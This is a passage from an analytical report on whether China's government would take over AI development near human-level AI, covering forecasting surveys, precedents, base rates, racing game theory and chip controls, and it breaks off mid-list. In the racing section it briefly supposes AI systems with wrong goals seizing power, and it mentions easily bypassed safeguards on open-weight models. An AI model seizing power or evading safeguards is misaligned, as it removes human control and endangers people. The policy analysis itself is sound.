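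Another difficulty is that people disagree about when HLMI will come. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. Someone who expects HLMI in 2030 will probably answer a question about the Chinese government with Xi Jinping and his current colleagues in mind. By 2047 Xi would be in his nineties, so anyone who expects HLMI then has to imagine leaders whose names may not yet be known. Averaging the two answers would mix forecasts about different governments.

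A better question could address some of these problems. For example, it could ask respondents to suppose that a developer in mainland China builds a system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035, and then to estimate the probability that, before training finished, a Party or government body had issued a specific rule or order allowing it to stop the training. A second question could ask whether the state had its own copy of the finished model before any public release. Respondents could answer both questions twice, once assuming that an American developer had already built such a system and once assuming that none had.

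Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions of this kind because an unconditional probability does little to help governments decide what to do. If experts thought an American state-led project would raise the chance of a Chinese one from 20% to 60%, that would matter far more to the US government than an overall figure of 40%.

Finding the right people to survey would be harder. Former American officials answer surveys about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is based on the views of 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The Chinese officials who know most about Beijing's plans could not speak so freely, and those who agreed to take part might repeat the official position. Foreign specialists could answer more honestly but would know less. Scholars and engineers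 who have recently left China might be the best compromise, although they may be more critical of the government than those who stayed.

Even then, outsiders might never find out who was right, because an order to a Chinese laboratory could stay secret for decades. Organisers sometimes ask respondents to predict what a panel of experts will later conclude instead, but that changes the meaning of the answer. Someone might put the chance of secret state control at 60% and the chance that experts will ever agree it happened at only 20%. Such questions are also easy to misreport. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its account of an early survey after readers noticed that it had misreported one of the results in this way.

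## Whether the state would take control as human-level AI approaches

No survey answers this question directly, so the best alternative is to examine the argument that Beijing would take over. A takeover here means creating a state-led project, in which the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. The argument has four premises:

- China's leaders come to believe that HLMI is near and decisive, meaning that whoever builds it first will gain a large advantage over everyone else.
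- They judge that their existing powers over AI companies are not enough.
- The state has the people, computing power and secrecy to run the project.
- The leaders accept any loss of speed that comes with state control.

All four premises could turn out to be true, but the one about existing powers is the most doubtful, because Beijing can already make private companies do a great deal without running them. Beijing is therefore more likely to tighten control in stages than to take over suddenly, although enough small steps could still produce a state-led project.

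### What would convince the leadership

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) thinks the leadership is already largely convinced of AGI's importance. He describes AGI as a top-priority project within increasingly centralised Party planning. In his view, success would close the gap with American companies and put the resulting models under Party control. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou) describes leading state-funded institutes that are trying to reach AGI by placing AI in real environments, with the Party's values built in.

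These accounts show that the state pays for AGI research, but the public evidence suggests that China's leaders are interested in AGI without being convinced that it is close. Their view could change quickly. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate points out that Liang Wenfeng met both the premier, Li Qiang, and Xi Jinping within weeks of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos made Chinese officials more anxious to protect the country's own models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). If one American model could have that effect, a system that could do most human work would probably convince the Politburo that AGI is close more quickly than any forecast would.

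The leaders' advisers may give them less reason to hurry. Qian notes that many Chinese scientists favour a route to AGI through action in the physical world, which takes much longer than having software rewrite software. She suggests that the shortage of chips makes this theory attractive, since the slower route gives China time to catch up and makes good use of its factories. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A leader who shared this view might see AGI as a very large step in automation, which wouldn't obviously require the state to run the laboratories.

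Experts also disagree about whether HLMI would be decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals would soon copy any breakthrough, as happened with nuclear weapons, where the American monopoly lasted only four years. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead would be permanent. But the Soviet Union ended that monopoly with a crash programme under state command, so even a short-lived lead can frighten a rival government into taking control.

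Leaders might also take control because they thought HLMI was dangerous, whether or not it gave anyone an advantage. This motive looks fairly weak now. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators still worry mainly about political content and much less about AI escaping human control. However, the commerce ministry justified its October 2026 draft export controls partly by the risk that someone could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, so official concern may be growing.

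### Whether existing powers are enough

The main objection to the takeover argument is that Beijing doesn't need to take over AI companies to direct them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China has so many ways to direct companies that it has less reason than Washington to seize them. These include licences, data rules, cybersecurity reviews, state contracts, access to computing power, special management shares and the Party committees inside companies.

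Party rules require a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members, including private companies. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no such formal role, but it gives officials a source of information and a way to pass on their wishes.

The draft export controls are an example of state control without ownership. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would restrict exports of the core technology behind models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Beijing used the same method in 2020, when the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. China added algorithms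 to its list of controlled exports, which gave it a say in any sale.

The best reply is that nearly all these powers cover what a company sells, publishes or sends abroad. A system close to HLMI might be most valuable inside the laboratory, where the filing rules for public chatbots don't apply. A Party committee could tell officials that a large training run was under way, but its members might not understand what the model could do. Leaders who believed the model would decide China's future might not accept second-hand reports.

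The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A laboratory becomes indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- AI causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold of ability while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
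- Beijing loses control over computing power, for example because companies train their models abroad.

It suggests that an American breakthrough may matter most. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access to models, control over chip allocation and direct instructions. Outright nationalisation would come only if those measures failed.

That is a strong argument against nationalisation but a weaker one against a state-led project. If officials had mandatory access to a company's best model and could cut off its chips during training, the project might pass Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test even while the founder still owned the company. So someone who thinks existing powers are nearly enough could still expect a state-led project, if it required only a couple of new rules from Beijing.

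### Whether the state could run the project

A state project near the frontier would need many of the people who now work for private developers. The state has some experts of its own, at places such as Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the laboratory arranges partnerships and pools resources to train large models. The state would also have fewer developers to bring together than it once did. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 100 models were on show at the Shanghai conference in 2025, but the number had fallen dramatically by 2026.

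The shortage of chips gives Beijing a new reason to pool them. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and Graylin and colleagues found that most frontier training still depended on this. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients more than a certain amount of computing power. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that the restrictions have largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer and more powerful chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, said that the restrictions and American measures against copying models together amounted to a short-term "total lockdown".

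If five companies each had 40,000 suitable chips and a competitive model needed 150,000, none could train it alone, but a single project with all 200,000 chips could. The scenario AI 2027 describes something similar, with all of China's new AI chips going to one site, the Centralized Development Zone, which holds about 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Incompatible chips would be as much of an obstacle here as in the national computing network. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, which engineers could not simply add to a cluster of Huawei chips. Chinese practitioners also told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the world's best, so the state might still not have enough good chips even if it took over every laboratory.

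RAND notes that limited computing power already forces Chinese companies to choose between training better models now and adapting to domestic chips that sanctions can't take away. A state project would face the same choice. Its managers could impose a decision, but they wouldn't have more chips than the companies do.

The state would also struggle to hide that such a project existed, even if it moved the work to a classified laboratory and stopped researchers from publishing. China's leading AI researchers are well known, and colleagues abroad would notice if many of them stopped publishing at the same time. Satellites could probably detect the large amounts of power and cooling that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips would need. Beijing might still be able to hide the project's achievements for some time.

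### What a takeover would cost

The usual reason to expect state control to slow development is that good researchers may leave or work less well under officials. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised laboratory with priority access to the state's chips could still fall behind if its best people left or its managers spent their time reporting to ministries. Beijing's policies on pay, talent and support for private firms suggest it understands this risk.

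A takeover could also cost companies their foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues found that few Chinese users pay for text-based AI and that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth. They also report that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can deter foreign customers. A state-led project would deter them much more. The government could replace the lost revenue, but would find it harder to replace what the companies learn from foreign users.

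The case for accepting these drawbacks is stronger if Chinese companies are already falling behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips.

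Whether state control would slow development therefore depends on what is holding Chinese AI back. If it is mainly short of ideas, a takeover would slow development, because researchers do their best work with some freedom. But if it is mainly short of chips, a takeover that pooled them might even speed up the largest training runs. The events of November 2026 make the shortage of chips look more important. They don't show that it is the main constraint, because part of the predicted delay comes from American companies making their models harder to copy, which a Chinese state project couldn't prevent.

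### Nuclear weapons, Ant and electric cars

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) describes China's long history of treating science as a way to build the state. Chinese governments have used very different methods over time, depending largely on their aims, as three cases show.

The nuclear and satellite programmes are the clearest case of state command. A special commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, coordinated the ministries, factories and institutes involved in the nuclear work. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in 1967. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years. China launched a satellite in 1970. Plain Sight's *After Dark*, a blog post, reports that Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has formally proposed giving AI research the same status as these programmes.

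This precedent shows that state command doesn't always mean slow progress. But China's scientists already knew that both bombs could be built, the government was the only customer, and there were no private companies to take over. The researchers also had very few other places to work. An AI programme would resemble the nuclear one most closely if an American laboratory had already shown that HLMI was possible by building it.

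The campaign against large internet companies in 2020 and 2021 took a different form. In November 2020, regulators stopped a share listing by the payments company Ant Group that would have raised more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. They then made Ant reorganise under the supervision of financial regulators. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC began a security review and had Didi's app removed from app stores. Didi later paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan and left the New York exchange.

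The state got most of what it wanted from Ant and Didi without nationalising either company. These cases are good evidence that Beijing's existing powers can be enough, even against very rich companies with famous founders. They also show how quickly policy can change, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the years up to early 2020 as a period of minimal regulation for AI. However, regulators were trying to stop the two companies from doing things. It would be much harder to use an app-store ban or a cancelled listing to make a laboratory build a system it didn't know how to build.

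The state subsidised the electric car industry and let companies compete. It never needed to choose one carmaker, since it could benefit from having several good ones. AI has had a similar turnover of companies. Wang mentions about 80,000 that dissolved or deregistered in two years, though many of these must only loosely count as AI companies.

Beijing's response to HLMI will therefore depend a lot on how its leaders see it. If they see it mainly as a way to raise productivity, they have good reason to keep subsidising competition, as they did with electric cars. If they see it mainly as a weapon, the nuclear programme is the obvious model. If they worry mainly that companies are becoming too powerful, they are more likely to repeat what they did to Ant and Didi. So far, their AI policy has mostly resembled their support for electric cars, with some of the discipline they applied to Ant.

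### A base rate from American inventions

A base rate is meant to keep forecasters from choosing precedents one at a time, which can support almost any conclusion. Forecasters collect past cases that resemble the one in question, calculate the share of them in which the event happened, and adjust that share for what is different this time.

An exploratory study of whether the US government will control the first AGI used Anderson-Samways's list of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023. It counted the government as in control of an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment, and it counted cases in which several parties shared control as fractions. By this measure, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 innovations, or 28%.

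The study then looked for conditions that made control more common:

| Type of innovation | Share under US government control |
|---|---|
| All cases | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 35% |
| In other years | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to at least $1 billion today | 38% |
| Lower cost | 24% |

AGI will probably be expensive, so the study also gave each costly case three times as much weight, which raised the overall figure to 31%. A separate calculation, assuming a cold war with China over the next ten years, gave 30%.

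These differences come from very few cases. Only eight of the innovations were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. If it had controlled two, the share would have been 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones.

A critic made a more basic objection, that the study applies the idea of government control too loosely. The study counts the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked independently, though American aircraft companies worked largely for the government during the Second World War. It also counts the decoding of the human genome as free of control, though the government started and directed the Human Genome Project and provided much of its funding. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, AI already counts as a private invention, because the government had little to do with the first neural networks. The reply was that individual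 labels may be wrong but are reasonable on average, and that nobody knows which step in developing AGI will be crucial.

The criticism matters more than this reply suggests. Changing the labels for both the aeroplane and the genome raises the base rate from 28% to 35%, if each counts as one full case. That increase of seven percentage points is as large as the gap between the whole list and the wartime cases. The critic's point about timing also matters, because a technology can begin in private hands and come under government control later, as AI would in a state takeover.

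The figure is even less useful for China. The list covers only American government control, and the figure from a Chinese list would depend heavily on its start date. Under Mao the state owned nearly all industry, so almost every major Chinese innovation would count as state-controlled. A list that began in 2000 would include many more innovations from private companies and give a much lower figure. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to decide which period HLMI will resemble, which is most of what the base rate was supposed to help with.

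### An illustration with numbers

Another way to reach a probability is to estimate the probability of each of the four premises and multiply them. The numbers below illustrate the method and are not a forecast. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Sceptical reader | Less sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think HLMI is near and decisive | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| They judge existing powers insufficient | 0.5 | 0.7 |
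| The state can run the project | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| They accept any loss of speed | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All four | about 0.15 | about 0.36 |

The less sceptical reader's estimates are only 0.1 or 0.2 higher on each line, but their total is more than twice as high. So two people can agree fairly closely on every premise and still disagree a lot about whether a takeover is likely.

Each number in the table is conditional, and forgetting the condition can easily make the total too low. For example, someone who sees only a 30% chance that Beijing will ever find its powers insufficient could need a much higher number for the table, because leaders who already believed that HLMI would decide the balance of power would demand far more control than they do today. A war over Taiwan could make several of the premises true at once.

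The product also leaves out other routes to state control. Beijing might take over a laboratory after a cyber attack or during a war, even if nobody in the leadership was thinking about HLMI. If the sceptical reader puts the chance of such a takeover at 10% whenever at least one premise fails, the total rises from about 0.15 to 0.23. But multiplying the premises' probabilities treats a takeover as certain once all four premises are true, when the leaders might still delay or disagree about who should run the project.

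### Outcomes between private and state-led

If the state doesn't take over AI companies, there is still a substantial chance that it will gain more control over them while they keep their names, owners and managers. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about the United States, predicts that the American government will gain control of AI developers one policy at a time rather than through a single project like the Manhattan Project. Such gradual control is at least as plausible in China, which already has more of the policies in place.

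| Outcome | What the state gains | Visible signs | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter licences | Power to delay or stop powerful models | New tests of cyber or research ability, or limits on the size of training runs | Ordinary safety regulation |
| Early sharing of models | A copy before the public has one | State bodies using models that nobody else can get | A company looking for large customers |
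| Officials in laboratories | Information, and perhaps a veto | New security posts, travel limits and fewer publications | Protection against theft |
| Pooled chips | Power to decide whose training goes first | New chips going to one site, and companies losing their own supply | An attempt to reduce waste |
| Forced consortium | Direction over several companies at once | Rivals sharing staff and code, then releasing one joint model | A voluntary merger |

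ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes two invented scenarios. In one, a powerful Zhipu model alarms the Party, which then begins to check new models for dangerous cyber abilities as well as political content. In the other, Ding Xuexiang hints in a speech that companies should share their breakthrough models. The idea of sharing models comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses in important software.

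Early sharing and state control over the chip supply could together create a state-led project, though neither would do so alone. Each policy could look like a modest response to a practical problem, so foreign observers waiting for a dramatic seizure might miss the change.

Writing in DigiChina's forum, the Trivium China analyst Kendra Schaefer attributes the 15th Five-Year Plan's heavy emphasis on using computing power efficiently to American export controls. The plan seeks this efficiency through national planning, local oversight and greater use of cloud services. If planners began taking chips away from successful companies, or reserved the best ones for a single training run, that would be a clearer sign of a state takeover than pooling chips.

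Cooperation between companies is a weaker sign. The Global Times article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers made their products work with a new SenseTime model on the day of its release in November 2026. The newspaper presents this as an example for the whole industry, so officials probably approve. But every chipmaker wants its chips to run popular models, and the companies still compete for the same customers. A forced consortium would require them to give up some of that competition.

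Statements by company leaders are not a reliable guide either. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. Earlier that month, The Straits Times had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, in meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories might not have known, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits might have been narrow. The three companies involved in the meetings probably did know. Under the draft export list that followed in October, open-source releases would receive licences automatically, which supports the idea that the limits were narrow.

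## What the expected state role implies for international competition

People outside China care about the state's role in AI largely because of an argument that other countries should race to build AGI first, or restrict China's access to chips. According to this argument, Chinese developers are in effect arms of the state, so if one of them took the lead, the Party would have the lead. On current evidence, the claim that developers are arms of the state is mostly wrong, but the argument depends more on whether a small lead would be decisive and whether Beijing would race regardless of what Washington did.

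### From Chinese companies to a race

According to Asia Society, American AI strategy rests on a belief that the first country to reach AGI will win a permanent advantage, and that the only rational policy is therefore to speed up at home and deny China chips. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it, and describes Chinese laboratories as under the Party's control. In January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made limits on chip sales more important, not less. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

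The ownership of Chinese AI developers gives little support to the claim that they are arms of the state. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of five leading developers by the data company WireScreen, traced 18.1% of the ownership of Moonshot's Chinese company to government bodies in August 2026, and state-linked investors own much less of DeepSeek. Lin credits market forces as much as the state for China's rise in AI, and thinks Washington has based its response on the assumption that Beijing planned that rise.

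A private company's lead in AI could become a lead for the Party. Suppose Moonshot, for purely commercial reasons, built a system that could do most AI research by itself. Officials could demand a copy the next day, and after what happened to Ant and Manus, the company would probably hand it over. Partial control would still have disadvantages for the Party compared with full control. Officials might learn about the system late or not understand it, and a company working alone would be less likely to build one, because it couldn't use its rivals' chips.

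Partial state control also gives foreign governments more ways to influence Chinese AI developers. A company that wants customers abroad has a reason to accept outside safety tests or avoid military contracts, and threats to its foreign business might sway it. Such threats would have much less effect on a laboratory that the Politburo directed and funded.

Racing China to develop AI and restricting its access to chips are also separate policies. A shortage of chips slows private and state laboratories alike, so the case for chip controls doesn't depend on China having a state project. The case for racing depends much more on what Beijing intends. A government might even restrict China so that it can slow its own development. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributed to Anthropic the view that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down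 too.

### The 2024 call for an American AGI project

The best-known proposal to race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the commission had left the details of its proposal to the executive branch, and that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. Such contracts would create a state-led project only if they gave the government control over training as well as the finished model.

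The commission offered little evidence that China was racing toward AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was. But a journalist quoted in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an online post and discussion, checked the 793-page report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections that recommended an American race. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged the two countries "neck and neck", but this judgement covered important technologies in general, with each country ahead in some of them.

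Kuiken himself argued more simply that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States needed to be the first mover. He did not need to prove that a Chinese state project exists, but his argument also makes the Chinese state's role almost irrelevant, because it would be the same if DeepSeek were entirely independent of the Party.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about itself. By racing, they mean letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive most decisions about frontier AI. They identify four assumptions behind it:

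- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both race than if neither does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs this view implies, then lower two of them. The table gives the payoff to one country.

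| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They lower the payoff when both countries race, because haste makes several disasters more likely. AI systems with the wrong goals might seize power, or a country might start a war to stop its rival from reaching AGI. They also lower the payoff for a country that races alone, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and rivals can catch up by copying models, stealing them or sabotaging the leader's data centres.

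Under the new payoffs, racing now neither helps nor hurts a country if its rival holds back, but it still helps if the rival races. The case against racing therefore also depends on the claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that a country's choice changes what its rival does.

Suppose the chance that China races is *q* if the United States holds back and *r* if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 3 − 3*q* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3 − 2*r*, so racing is better only if *r* is less than 1.5*q*. If an American race would raise the chance of a Chinese one from 30% to 70%, holding back is better, by 2.1 to 1.6. If it would only raise the chance from 70% to 90%, racing is better, by 1.2 to 0.9. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the general result holds for any payoffs in this order.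 Racing makes sense if China would very probably race anyway, and is much harder to justify if it would not.

The case for restraint would be much stronger if the risk of human extinction made a reckless race between two countries worse than losing to a rival. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their table.

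### Could a Western project create its own rival?

If Beijing has no state-led AGI project, an American project justified as a response to one could help push Beijing into starting it. Chinese leaders who saw Washington pooling chips and researchers might conclude that AGI was close and decisive, and that restraint was pointless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there was no race in 2025, because governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. RAND similarly found that officials in Beijing talked mainly about AI's economic uses. They wanted AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries.

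Some of these signs have since weakened, but on balance Beijing still doesn't seem to be racing. The national AI fund owns part of DeepSeek, Chinese researchers reportedly face travel limits, and the government has drafted export controls on models. But Chinese companies still release strong models. The strongest evidence of a race would be a large share of the country's chips going to one project under state ownership or contract, and there is no public sign of that.

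The main weakness of this argument is that intentions can change quickly. The Politburo could decide to race within days of an American breakthrough, and the decision might stay secret for months. The absence of a project in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2029. If China did start to race, a country that had relied on that absence would have to improve its security and find computing power in a hurry.

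It is also unclear how much difference an American government project would make. Private American progress has already alarmed Beijing, as its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos showed, so Washington may not be able to avoid a race just by leaving AI development to private companies. A government project would still send a clearer signal, because Chinese leaders could no longer dismiss talk of AGI as marketing.

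A government can prepare for a Chinese AGI project without starting its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that an American project have a body to track rivals' progress and plan for a crisis, and that its leaders stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly. The US government could set up such a body now, and it could also help companies protect their models, which would be useful whether or not China decides to race.

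### American stakes in AI companies

Washington has also considered a milder form of involvement. In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly talking to OpenAI and other laboratories about buying shares in them before they went public. The column *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) describes support on both the left and the right for a public fund that would let citizens share in the wealth from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas.

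Zhang, a law professor, warns that a government that owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest. It may hesitate to act against the company over safety or competition, and the company may become too big to fail. Either effect could increase the risk of an accident, even if the government did not want to race.

She thinks China's purpose is different. In her account, the Chinese government runs its technology sector like a digital platform. It attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. By investing in DeepSeek, it can encourage the company to design its models for Chinese chips, which increases demand for those chips. This fits the government's aims, and the Manus case is a good example of how it makes leaving hard for companies. But DeepSeek was already working closely with Huawei before the state fund bought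 its shares, so the stake may reward that cooperation but can't have caused it. American export controls also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to work with Huawei.

If the US government bought shares in OpenAI, Chinese analysts could reason as Americans do about DeepSeek, calling OpenAI an arm of the American state and treating its lead as the government's. A small shareholding would be weak evidence for that conclusion, but the conclusion could still influence the Chinese government. Analysts would have less reason to reach it if a fund held the shares without voting rights and there were a published list of decisions the US government could not make.

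### Rivals misjudged before

The Manhattan Project is a model for racing, but also a warning about misjudging rivals. The physicist Leo Szilard at first kept quiet about how a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build one only when he came to believe that Germany was doing so (henryaj, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*). But the German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were. The American project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima nine months later.

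The Americans still had good reason to start. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe, so even a modest chance of one justified a large effort. But the project had enough momentum to continue after that reason was gone. It also helped create a different rival, since Soviet spies reported on it and Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. American intelligence then made the opposite mistake, estimating that the Soviet Union would most likely need until 1953 to build a bomb, when in fact the Soviets tested one in 1949.

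Western forecasts have also both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. *Neuron Makers* quotes a 2017 prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) reports that the researcher Jeffrey Ding thought such claims exaggerated Chinese strength. The next few years mostly supported Ding, since American companies led the development of large language models. But after DeepSeek's success, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected statements from people concerned about AI safety who had underestimated China, including a claim that it had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build AGI.

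The claim about resources now looks weak, but the claim about interest is harder to judge. The post treats DeepSeek's success as evidence against both. Several people replied that a company can build excellent models without its government racing to AGI, and the journalist who had criticised the commission's report added that DeepSeek had probably made the Party more interested. Ability and intention need separate evidence, and outsiders have little evidence of what the government intends. Sinica Podcast attributes the repeated surprise at such successes partly to the shortage of foreign reporters in China and partly to an old stereotype that Chinese people copy rather than invent.

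### How far behind are Chinese models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has published one of the more careful estimates of the gap. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The tests used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

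This finding covers only cyber tasks, so Chinese models might be further behind in scientific research, for example, or closer in translation. It also covers only open-weight models, which excludes ByteDance's closed Doubao models and any models that Chinese laboratories haven't released. American companies have unreleased models too, so comparing release dates can miss part of their lead.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks, but still well behind the leading American models. But the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that China was no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. These findings could both be true, because the committee relied mainly on a newer Zhipu model.

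It is also hard to judge how much a four-month gap affects a country's power. The gap could matter enormously if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, but very little if progress were slow. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that using AI widely matters more than having the most advanced models, and that China may already be years ahead in using AI in its factories, ports and hospitals. If so, the United States could have the best model and still fall behind economically.

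### What a larger state role would change

Export controls would become more important and easier for China to offset. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two American policies. The looser policy would let Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The stricter policy would enforce limits on renting and smuggling, and withdraw licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

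| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are national totals, but a training run uses the chips of one project. Suppose the United States has 12 units of computing power, split equally between four laboratories, and China has one unit, split equally between five. Each American laboratory then has 15 times as much as each Chinese one. If Beijing put all its chips into a single project, each American laboratory would have only three times as much as that project. In practice the gap would narrow less than that, because many Chinese chips don't work well together. But controls designed to slow separate companies would do less to slow a state project, and they would also give Beijing a reason to start one.

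A larger state role would also make it riskier to sell chips to any Chinese company, however commercial, because the state could redirect the chips. The US-China commission reported in 2026 that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Washington already treats military access to these chips as a serious risk. It can currently ask who the customer is, but knowing this would help very little if the state led the project.

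The risk of theft would also grow. A Chinese company can copy some of an American model's abilities on its own by asking the model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, but stealing the model itself is more likely to take an intelligence service. If the state had its own project, that service would have a stronger motive to steal and could give the model to one trusted laboratory instead of choosing between competing companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the fifth level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. This is a problem for supporters of racing, because an American laboratory that moved faster without better security would mostly be giving China a better model to steal.

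A state-led project would probably change military use of AI most at the frontier. The Chinese army can already download open-weight models, but such a project could give it the strongest models before anyone else had them, along with engineers to adapt them. Foreign governments would then have to plan for abilities they had never been able to test.

The state would also have good reason to stop releasing its best models. That would reduce one danger, since AISI warns that strong open-weight models have safeguards that are easy to bypass and leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. But American companies would lose a source of cheap models, and outsiders would lose their best way of measuring Chinese progress. AISI could estimate a gap of four to seven months because anyone can download DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models. Without such releases, foreign governments would have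 to rely much more on intelligence reports, as the Americans did with Germany.

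## What the expected state role implies for agreements between governments

A state-led project in China would make it harder for other countries to check whether Beijing was keeping an agreement to limit AI, but easier for Beijing to keep it, because officials would already control the training. With many private developers, outsiders can see a good deal, but the government has to make every company obey. The agreements China has made so far require too little to test either arrangement.

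### What an agreement needs

An agreement to limit AI development needs four things from the Chinese side:

- someone with the authority to sign it
- the power to make Chinese developers obey
- a small enough number of sites for other countries to watch
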